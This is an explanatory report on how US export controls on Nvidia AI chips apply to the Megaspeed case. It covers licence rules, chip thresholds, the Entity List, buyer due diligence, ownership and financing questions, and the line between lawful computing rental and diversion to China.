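# What the Alice Huang case reveals about enforcing US AI chip export controls

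## The export rules and the case in outline

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence from data centres in South-East Asia, a type of business known in the trade as a neocloud. Alice Huang (Huang Le in Chinese) founded it and was still its chief executive in June 2025. It bought chips from Nvidia, the American company whose processors most AI developers use. In late 2026 newspapers reported allegations that Megaspeed had helped move Nvidia chips into China in breach of US export rules, and on 23 November the US government put the company on its trade blacklist. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post, found no report of criminal charges against the company.

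Coverage of the case often conflates three claims that need separate evidence: that Nvidia hardware is in China, that it got there unlawfully, and that it got there through Megaspeed. A photograph of an Nvidia server in Shanghai would support only the first claim. Whether sending the server there broke the law depends on the model and the date, because Washington has changed its rules for individual chips several times. Even a server that arrived unlawfully could have come from many sellers other than Megaspeed.

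### Why the United States restricts AI chips

Training one of the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. US policy rests on the idea that a rival who cannot get the chips will struggle to build the models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the ability of companies headquartered in China to obtain the computing power for frontier AI, whether for military or civilian purposes. It traces the policy to October 2022 and says the government has since widened the controls "in fits and starts".

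Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued against the policy for years. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The usual commercial argument is that Chinese customers who cannot buy from Nvidia will buy Chinese chips instead, which will fund the development of better ones. But in 2026 Beijing turned away most deliveries of a fairly advanced chip that Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher cited by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. If so, more American sales would do little to keep China dependent on Nvidia, although a defender of Jensen Huang's view could reply that the controls pushed Beijing onto this course.

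### Licences, diversion and the Entity List

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on which goods, software and technology need a licence to be sent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules and grants licences for particular transactions. Most commercial goods do not need a licence. Whether a shipment needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

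The EAR cover certain foreign-made products that depend on US technology, so they apply to Nvidia's processors even when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, never enter the United States. The rules also apply after the first sale. They regulate sending a server from Taiwan to Singapore, sending it on from Singapore to China (a re-export), and handing it from one company to another inside Malaysia (an in-country transfer). A reseller in Kuala Lumpur with no American staff can therefore break US law.

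Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a user, use or country that the rules do not permit. In the simplest version, a buyer in a country where the chips can be sent without a licence orders them and quietly ships them onward. BIS tries to catch this with end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that the goods are where the exporter said they would be and are being used as the exporter said. Its agents have no police powers abroad and depend on the host government for access.

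When a shipment does need a licence, the outcome depends largely on which review policy BIS applies. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its facts. A change in review policy can therefore make a nearly unobtainable chip obtainable while the licence requirement stays the same, as happened with one Nvidia model in January 2026.

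The Entity List, or trade blacklist, applies to named parties instead of products. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), it covers parties for whom there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that they have acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of doing so. This standard is well below the proof required for a criminal conviction. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, adds names by majority vote but can remove them only unanimously. Risk of diversion is an established ground for listing. The same 2024 rule, which added 140 entities, listed a group of Chinese test-equipment companies on that ground.

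Exporters can still supply a listed party if they obtain a licence. In a separate announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that they "can always apply for a license", though the review policy is generally a presumption of denial. Megaspeed's entry follows this pattern, with a licence requirement for everything subject to the EAR.

The Commerce and Justice Departments enforce the export rules. Commerce, through BIS, grants or refuses licences, runs end-use checks, investigates, imposes civil penalties and publishes the Entity List. Justice prosecutes crimes. A company can be on the Entity List without facing criminal charges, which was Megaspeed's position in late November 2026.

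For most of the period in question, a Singapore buyer was an easy customer to supply. An exporter could normally ship Nvidia's best chips there without a licence, provided that neither the buyer nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China and the exporter knew of no forbidden use. That is why the question of who stood behind Megaspeed carries so much weight. The position changed on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau regards as posing a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule also restricts shipments to data centres anywhere that supply large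 amounts of computing to Chinese companies over a network. BIS presented this in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

### Which chips could go to China, and when

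The controls on chips work mainly through performance thresholds, and Nvidia has more than once designed a product to sit just underneath them. The central measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Nvidia's H100, the best-known chip of the Hopper generation, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800.

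In October 2022 BIS set the threshold at 4,800, but only for chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The H100 exceeded both thresholds. The government had already told Nvidia in August 2022, before the chip was on general sale, that it needed a licence to send the H100 to China. Nvidia responded to the October rule with the H800, essentially an H100 with its connections slowed to about 400 gigabytes a second, and sold it in China from early 2023 without a licence.

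BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the condition about connection speed and adding a test of performance relative to chip area. The H800 now needed a licence, and the requirement took effect for Nvidia on 23 October. Nvidia then built the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 was just under a lower threshold of 2,400 in the new rules. The H20 still had very fast memory, which matters a lot for running a finished model rather than training one. In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20 as well. Three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

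The H200 pairs the H100's computing power with larger and faster memory. It exceeded the export-control threshold from its launch, and for its first two years BIS reviewed applications to send it to China under a presumption of denial. After a summit with the Chinese president Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the government moved the H200 to case-by-case review, subject to security conditions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, so weaker Hopper models such as the H100 also qualify.

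Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceeds both limits. The GB200 and GB300 combine Blackwell chips with Nvidia's own Grace processor, and Nvidia's partners sell them mostly as complete racks. An exporter may apply for a licence to ship these Grace Blackwell chips but should expect a refusal, and Technopolis News describes them simply as export-banned.

| Chip | To China without a licence | To China with a licence | In practice barred |
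|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | Early 2023 to 23 October 2023 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 | October 2023 to January 2026 |
| H100 | Never | Case-by-case review since January 2026 | August 2022 to January 2026 |
| H200 | Never | Case-by-case review since January 2026 | Launch to January 2026 |
| H20 | Early 2024 to April 2025 | Since summer 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| GB200 | Never | No reported approval | Since launch |
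| GB300 | Never | No reported approval | Since launch |

The dates in the table are shipment dates, and a document that mentions a chip may have been written long after the chip was shipped. A loan agreement signed in 2026 could list H800 servers that a Chinese company bought legally in the summer of 2023. An H200 that entered China in 2025 is much harder to explain as a legal purchase, and a GB300 is hard to explain at any date. BIS does not publish individual licences, so the lack of any reported approval for Blackwell chips such as the GB300 is strong evidence, but not proof, that none exists.

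A Chinese company's use of a chip does not prove that the chip is in China. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell hardware, which is a sweeping claim from a small outlet. In the same article, the export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens says that the training may have taken place in data centres outside China, in which case the models would not be evidence of smuggling.

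### What may lawfully go to China in late 2026

The rules allow Hopper chips to be exported to China with a licence but prohibit exports of Blackwell chips. Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff, and then to China.

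*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more buyers were getting licences but deliveries were still negligible. By then the obstacle was largely on the Chinese side. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing began to admit H200s in August under its own case-by-case import licences. Each company's US allowance was thought to be 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, according to Reuters, and some 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports.

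US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips stocked in Hong Kong have already arrived in China, lawfully if the licences cover them. The Chinese authorities regard the same chips as still awaiting import.

The count of 600,000 chips is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that comes to $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Perhaps Nvidia recorded many of the sales in other quarters or has not recorded them yet, or perhaps the count is too high.

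On the same call, Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, and the company left them out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, so her statement does not establish Technopolis News's interpretation that Nvidia was choosing to leave the Chinese market. Nvidia stopped using its licences, but the US policy of reviewing H200 applications one by one remained in place.

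### Nvidia and the two Huangs

Jensen Huang and Alice Huang are not related, according to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026). Their names became publicly linked on 29 October 2026, when The New York Times, citing US intelligence sources, reported that they had a "close relationship" and that Alice Huang was suspected of spying for China and of steering chips there through Megaspeed. Beijing dismisses the spying claim as a "smear". Alice Huang has not commented since the news broke, and her whereabouts are unknown. Megaspeed says that she left in August 2025 and that its business is legitimate. Other reports have since described loan filings that place Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre linked to her.

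Jensen Huang admitted to several extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, and resigned on 12 November. He gave up his board seat along with the posts of president and chief executive. Kress took over on an interim basis, and on 17 November Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk.

On 22 November the directors voted unanimously to return Jensen Huang to all three positions, and Nvidia announced the decision the next day, 11 days after his resignation, according to *Nvidia Restores Jensen Huang as CEO After 11-Day Leadership Gap* (EconoTimes, 2026). The board said that input from the US government had left it confident that he posed no national security risk, according to *'I can't wait to get back to work'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump also said that the United States had "no reason to believe" that he did. An independent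 investigation into the episode continues.

Hours after Nvidia's announcement, the Commerce Department posted its decision to blacklist Megaspeed. The two decisions do not necessarily conflict, though their timing made it look as if they did. The board was judging whether one man was a security risk as the head of Nvidia, while Commerce was judging whether seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand might divert chips in future. Neither had to decide whether Megaspeed had already sent chips to China.

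The Department of Justice (2026) published the fullest official account of the inquiry on 17 November, in a joint statement with Commerce. The two departments confirm a criminal investigation of Megaspeed and promise to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". They accuse neither Jensen Huang nor Nvidia of an offence. They mention Nvidia only to say that investigators asked it for sales records and that it then put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. Nvidia faces a shareholder lawsuit over statements about Megaspeed, but Bot Mutiny points out that the complaint contains only allegations.

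### Chronology

- **2024:** The Commerce Department opens an investigation into Megaspeed after noticing suspicious activity.
- **May 2025:** Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.
- **June 2025:** BIS agents and Singaporean officers carry out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang.
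- **After the June 2025 check:** The Justice Department takes the lead in the criminal investigation.
- **August 2025:** Alice Huang leaves Megaspeed, by the company's account.
- **January 2026:** The US government begins to review H200 exports to China case by case.
- **August 2026:** Beijing begins to admit H200 chips under its own import licences.
- **29 October 2026:** The New York Times publishes its first report on Jensen Huang and Alice Huang.
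- **12 November 2026:** Jensen Huang resigns from Nvidia.
- **15 November 2026:** BIS announces its rule on remote access to advanced chips.
- **17 November 2026:** The Commerce and Justice departments issue their joint statement on Megaspeed.
- **17 November 2026:** Kress tells investors that Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China.
- **19 November 2026:** The remote-access rule takes effect.
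- **22 November 2026:** Nvidia's board votes to reinstate Jensen Huang.
- **23 November 2026:** Nvidia announces Jensen Huang's return, effective at once.
- **23 November 2026:** Commerce files the rule that adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List.
- **24 November 2026:** Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says that investigations into Megaspeed are continuing.
- **3 December 2026:** Deccan Chronicle's *Missed Nvidia for Like 2 Weeks* (2026) reports Jensen Huang's jokes about his absence.

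## Checking who the buyer is before a sale

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary began importing restricted Nvidia chips in June 2024. At the time, sales to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence unless the buyer or its parent was based in China. BIS does not vet sales that need no licence, so the control worked only if the seller knew who the buyer was.

### What the law requires and what BIS advises

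The law requires exporters to be right about a buyer's ownership and headquarters, but it does not prescribe how to check them. An exporter that ships a controlled chip without a licence to a company with a Chinese parent breaks the EAR even if it honestly believed the buyer was a Singaporean firm. BIS can fine it for the mistake, but to convict it, prosecutors would have to prove that it acted wilfully. The law also forbids supplying a party on the Entity List without a licence, or going ahead with a deal while knowing that it involves a violation. Knowledge here includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

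BIS mostly advises sellers on how closely to check a buyer, through "know your customer" guidance published alongside the regulations. A seller can normally accept what a customer says about who it is and how it will use the goods. If the seller notices a warning sign, or red flag, it has to make inquiries, and if it cannot resolve the doubt, it should hold off on the sale or take the matter to BIS. The general list of red flags, which is old and fairly simple, includes a customer with little or no business background, a product that does not fit the buyer's line of work, reluctance to discuss the end use, and an offer of cash for something expensive that buyers would normally finance.

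In May 2025 BIS issued further guidance specific to AI chips. It advises sellers to find out whether a new customer was founded after October 2022, when the chip controls began; where its parent is headquartered; and whether the data centre has enough power and cooling for the equipment. By then Megaspeed had already received most of the nearly $2 billion of hardware described in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). Judging a 2024 sale by the 2025 list would be unfair, but the general list applied throughout.

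Export rules did not require sellers to trace the source of a customer's money. Before the remote-access rule of November 2026, they also did not require chip sellers to routinely identify the people who would rent computing from a cloud company. It was still sensible to ask a buyer like Megaspeed about both, and an evasive reply would have been a red flag.

### From 7Road's subsidiary to a major Nvidia customer

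Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). The New York Times found that its parent, 7Road, is a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. In *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) also uses corporate records to connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment.

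CNN's investigation of 14 November 2026 describes an inactive gaming subsidiary that became one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips within three years. William George, a trade-data investigator, told CNN that it was "incredibly hard" not to see a Chinese state-sponsored network for evading the controls (quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip to China?*, 2026). That is one investigator's interpretation. The company's former parent had state investors, but that does not show that the state directed the company after its sale.

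Thairath Online reports that 7Road sold the subsidiary to Huang Le Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company that Alice Huang controlled. It places the spin-off five months after the first US chip controls, in about March 2023. Those controls covered shipments to China but not to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS announced rules covering such subsidiaries in October 2023, and they took effect in November. 7Road therefore did not sell the subsidiary to escape the rule about Chinese parents, unless someone guessed that the rule was coming.

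Alice Huang's removal as Megaspeed's managing director fits the timing better. The company listed her in that post for its first eight months and then removed her from it in its paperwork, according to The New York Times. Counting from March, that comes to roughly November 2023, when the new rule took effect. No source gives the reason, and the match may be a coincidence. Huang was still running the company as chief executive in June 2025.

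Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in early 2024, and the large shipments began that June. Bloomberg (2026) reports that Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia.

### What Nvidia approved

According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed won Nvidia's "stamp of approval" within four days of its creation in 2023. The legal entity was already eight years old, so "creation" presumably means its relaunch under the new name. Four days is very little time to find out who is behind a business that has just changed hands. However, Nvidia may have started checking before the relaunch, and accepting a company as a commercial partner is a different decision from clearing a shipment for export. Nvidia also had more than a year between the approval and the first big deliveries, which was plenty of time for a proper check.

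The approval was still valuable to Megaspeed, which has described itself as a "premier business partner of Nvidia", according to Tom's Hardware. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), although Nvidia says it had banned all sales to the company 17 months earlier.

Nvidia checked Megaspeed's ownership at some point. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times in October 2025 that, according to the compliance team, the company that owned and ran Megaspeed had its headquarters outside China and "no China shareholders". A person close to the compliance division said Nvidia took Megaspeed for a newcomer that would compete with American cloud companies. Nvidia officials said Megaspeed had raised no red flags, but Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the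 Biden administration, saw "many red flags", including the ownership claims and possible ties to sanctioned entities.

Bartnick's argument is stronger on this point. The general list of red flags included a buyer with little business background and a product that does not fit the buyer's line of work. A dormant gaming subsidiary that starts ordering hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI servers shows both. But a red flag calls for inquiry and does not forbid the sale, and Nvidia can say that its ownership review was the inquiry. Whether that review went far enough is still in dispute.

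Nvidia was often not the exporter, either. Most of the chips reached Malaysia in servers from Aivres, a Californian company that the data firm WireScreen identifies as a subsidiary of the Chinese group Inspur. As the exporter, Aivres had the primary duty to establish whether a shipment needed a licence. Aivres did not respond to The New York Times, and no public account describes what it checked.

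### Owners and headquarters

Nvidia's finding of "no China shareholders" is hard to compare with the company records because Nvidia has not dated it. If it described 2023, when Alice Huang's offshore company was the owner, it would be questionable. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) identifies her as a resident of Hong Kong, which counts as China under the export rules. If it described a later date, it may have been formally accurate, since by October 2025 the registered owner was a shell company belonging to James Tan, a Singaporean director based in Shanghai.

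Reporters could not find Tan. The New York Times followed the shell company's address to an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach him. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, looked for Tan Yong Pong, 54, apparently the same man, at the address of another company he owned, but found a co-working space with no record of the company. A year later Liang (2026), in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, visited the registered address of Megaspeed's parent company, Swiftdata, and found the design firm there. Swiftdata had moved its registration to that address only that April, so a seller could not have noticed this mismatch in 2024.

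The subsidiary that received the chips would have been easier to check. Speedmatrix's address on the shipping records was a dilapidated shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign over it. *Megaspeed Filings List Australian Newsagent as Kai Kang's Home Address* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives another example, relaying a Reuters report about the sole officer of Megaspeed's American and Australian affiliates. An odd address gives a seller with a nine-figure order a reason to send someone to visit, though it proves nothing about who owns the company. Many honest companies register at an accountant's office, and a firm that keeps its servers in rented data centres needs little office space.

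C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that also contributed analysis to The New York Times's investigation, describes a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. But nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese company owned Megaspeed when the chips arrived.

Megaspeed looks more vulnerable over where its headquarters are. A human resources manager in the Singapore office told The New York Times that most of the directors lived in China and seldom visited. Only two employees were in the office that day. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Alice Huang was not based in Singapore, although she was chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers". If the people in charge were running Megaspeed from Shanghai, BIS could argue that its real headquarters were in China and that every restricted shipment had needed a licence, regardless of who owned its shares. Megaspeed maintains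 that it is a Singapore-based company and complies with US export rules, and no authority has publicly ruled on where its headquarters are.

Accounts differ on how important she was inside the company. In about August 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official that she was "not as important" there as she made out, according to a person familiar with the call (Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc). But Singapore's police found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role, and they issued a stern warning. The police account is the stronger of the two because they had interviewed her and investigated the company.

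### Where the money came from

The New York Times could not establish how a business as young as Megaspeed paid for billions of dollars' worth of chips. Benzinga reports that Culper Research, a short seller, alleged in May 2026 that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was secretly financing Megaspeed through shell companies. Culper also said that Megaspeed's balance sheet had grown from $33 million to $3 billion in one year, almost entirely through $2.9 billion of "refundable deposits" from unnamed sources.

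Culper profits if Nvidia's shares fall, so its inferences deserve caution. But it cited public company filings in Singapore and Malaysia, as Bollwerk points out in *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA*, so others can check its figures. Press reporting in Singapore also provides some support. In *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, Cheong and Liang (2026) traced a financing connection between Alibaba and Megaspeed through their local units.

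If the money did come from Alibaba, the effect on the licence requirement would depend on what Alibaba got in return. If it was paying in advance for computing time, it would have been a customer, and before November 2026 Chinese companies could in many cases lawfully rent chips abroad. If it was lending the money and controlled the borrower, it would start to resemble a parent company, and a Chinese parent would have triggered the licence requirement. If it was paying for servers that were going on to China, the payment would have been part of an unlawful export.

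A seller in mid-2024 could have asked the buyer how it planned to pay, even though the accounts did not yet exist. Most suppliers would want to know this for a first order of this size, for purely commercial reasons. Neither Nvidia nor Aivres has publicly said what Megaspeed told them.

### The Century companies and the family

Reports that link Alice Huang to a data centre in Shanghai rely on a group of Chinese companies with similar names. Century Huatong, a gaming company, developed the Yangtze River Delta project, the Shanghai complex that appears in the equipment filings. It now fully controls Century Longteng. Century Litong, which rents out servers, started in 2023 as a subsidiary of Century Longteng. Lettall Electronic, a Chinese equipment maker, invested in Century Litong that year and owned all of it by mid-2024.

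Huang's relatives appear in the records of several of these companies, according to a Reuters investigation relayed by China Money Network. Her husband, Kang Wei, was Century Longteng's executive director in 2022. An investment company associated with him and her sister, Huang Yu, held shares in Century Longteng before Century Huatong took full control. Huang Yu also controlled Wuhu Century Longteng, part of the same corporate network, until early 2026. Reuters could not reach Huang, her husband or her sister for comment, and Century Huatong and Century Litong did not respond.

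| Tie | Record that shows it | Visible in mid-2024? | Effect on Megaspeed's licence requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7Road was Megaspeed's parent until 2023 | Company and business registrations | Yes | Licence needed if 7Road had kept control; otherwise none |
| Alice Huang was executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road | Corporate records reviewed by The New York Times | Probably, to a seller who researched her career | None by itself |
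| Century Huatong holds an interest in 7Road | Corporate records reviewed by Reuters | Probably, but the date of the investment is unreported | None once 7Road had sold Megaspeed |
| Alice Huang was a director of a company now 70 per cent owned by Century Huatong | Corporate records reviewed by Reuters | Unclear, as her dates there are unreported | None by itself |
| Kang Wei was executive director of Century Longteng | Government announcement from 2022 | Yes, to someone who knew whom he had married | None by itself |
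| Kang Wei and Huang Yu had an interest in Century Longteng through an investment company | Corporate records reviewed by Reuters | Unclear, as the dates are unreported | None by itself |
| Century Litong began as a subsidiary of Century Longteng | Corporate records and Lettall's disclosures | Yes | None |
| Huang Yu controlled Wuhu Century Longteng through investment vehicles | Corporate records reviewed by Reuters | Unclear | None by itself |

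Only the tie to 7Road could have changed the licence requirement directly, and that would have taken proof that the sale was a sham. But a seller who knew that the founder's husband and sister had interests in Chinese data-centre companies would have had good reason to ask for stronger assurances, and perhaps to turn down the order. People close to the buyer had a use for the same chips in China, where they could not lawfully buy them. These family ties do not make Megaspeed a Chinese company or show that any of its chips went to the founder's relatives.

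Tencent, the Chinese technology group that owns about a tenth of Century Huatong, says it has never had a commercial relationship with Megaspeed. That stake should not count as a tie between Tencent and Megaspeed.

Nvidia was better placed than most sellers to notice the overlap, because Century Litong is one of its preferred cloud partners, although Reuters does not say since when. But company registers do not normally list marriages or kinship, so an ordinary database search would have missed the connection unless someone at Nvidia knew the family. The Wire China has raised wider doubts about how Nvidia vets its partners in China, after finding that some had won contracts from blacklisted or military-affiliated bodies. Some of those tenders specified Nvidia chips, though the records did not show that every deal included them. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, told the publication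 that Nvidia "should be doing more due diligence".

### The relationship between the two Huangs

Megaspeed was registered in Singapore, but it had been split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023. A seller checking such a buyer therefore needs to look at its past owners, its funding and where the chips will be used, as well as where it is registered. Compliance staff also need to be able to turn a customer down, which is harder when the order is large. Having outside lawyers review such an account can make a refusal easier.

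The dates are suggestive but incomplete. The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia …* dates the relationship to at least 2023, the year of Nvidia's approval, and claims that their rapport eased the shipment of billions of dollars' worth of chips. It is not clear when the relationship became intimate. One technology executive told The New York Times that in June 2024, at a bar in Taipei, Alice Huang bet him and other executives that she could get Jensen Huang to join them, and that he promptly appeared. A person close to Nvidia said he had planned to attend anyway. The first big shipments arrived within weeks, but orders of that size usually take months to arrange, so the evening is poor evidence that her access to him led to the sale.

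Nvidia first defended the dealings as ordinary. Jensen Huang said on 29 October 2026 that his interactions with Alice Huang "have been related to Megaspeed" and were "completely normal and not unusual", according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). Ten days later, after he had acknowledged to the company that they had been intimate, Nvidia opened an investigation. His first account was therefore wrong about their personal relationship. The commercial dealings may still have been proper, but his assurance is now weak evidence of that, and the board's investigation will have to use Nvidia's own files to establish whether they were.

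Stanciuc, again drawing on Bloomberg, reports that in late summer 2025 Teter called the Commerce official in charge of chip controls and asked whether BIS had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. A supplier might reasonably want to know why the authorities were holding the head of a major customer. Given what Jensen Huang later admitted, investigators might also want to know who asked Teter to call.

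Separately, the New York Times reported in October 2026 that US intelligence officials believed China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, had recruited Alice Huang to gather information. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) recounts that officials discovered the relationship while watching her as part of the chip-smuggling inquiry. Beijing denies the spying allegation. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage, so its decision not to prosecute her is not evidence for or against the claim. Nobody has made the underlying intelligence public.

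Nvidia says it has no reason to believe that its secrets or national security were compromised, and that the claims of diversion through Megaspeed were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026) reports that, according to Megaspeed, Huang left on 30 August 2025 and "currently has no role with the Company". Megaspeed has hired outside lawyers to look into the reports, which it describes as "not supported by verifiable evidence". Even if that date is right, Huang was in charge when Megaspeed bought hardware between June 2024 and June 2025.

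Jensen Huang says the US government had not told him of the suspicion. If nobody else at Nvidia knew of it either, the company could not have considered it when it approved Megaspeed.

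## Telling lawful computing rental from unlawful diversion

A seller who had worked out who owned Megaspeed would still have needed to know what the company wanted the chips for. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. Until 19 November 2026, this could be lawful even when the customer could not lawfully have bought the same chips. Proof that a Chinese company used Megaspeed's machines therefore does not by itself prove diversion.

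### What the rules said about renting

The EAR apply when an item crosses a border or changes hands. When a developer in Hangzhou logs in to a server in Malaysia, data travels between them, but the server stays in Malaysia with its owner. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing capacity in this way was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software that foreign customers could use remotely but not download. The 2009 opinion also covered the training of large language models on thousands of rented chips, although that practice began later.

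The rules are stricter if a Chinese company owns the data centre. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company, wherever it is located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese firm could rent computing power from a Malaysian operator without a licence, but an exporter would need one to supply the chips to the firm's own Malaysian subsidiary.

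In January 2025 the Biden administration folded this requirement into a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce that scheme's new requirements. Some exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, states that it had not. Anyone who supplied a Chinese-owned data centre in the year between the two announcements might plead honest confusion, which would help more against a criminal charge than against a fine. The guidance also allows bona fide data centre operators to keep using and servicing their existing equipment until further notice.

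A separate rule would extend controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended it until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The suspension does not affect the licence requirement for Chinese-owned chip buyers.

Renting was also subject to the rules on weapons and military intelligence. In May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models for Chinese parties. BIS warned that an exporter might need a licence if it knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A cloud company that used chips this way after delivery might need one too. Here too, an operator could not protect itself by declining to ask how its chips would be used. But training an ordinary commercial chatbot for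 a Chinese company did not meet this test, even if an army might later find it useful.

### Four cases with the same 1,000 chips

Whether an exporter needs a licence to ship 1,000 H100s to Malaysia or directly to Shanghai depends on who receives them and when.

| What happens to the chips | Before 17 November 2023 | 17 November 2023 to 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
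| A non-Chinese operator in Malaysia rents them to a Chinese AI developer | No licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary owns them in Malaysia | No licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A non-Chinese buyer in Malaysia trucks them onward to China | Licence needed for the onward move | Licence needed for the onward move | Licence needed for the sale and for the onward move |
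| The exporter ships them to Shanghai | Licence needed, refusal expected | Licence needed, refusal expected until January 2026 | Licence needed, case-by-case review |

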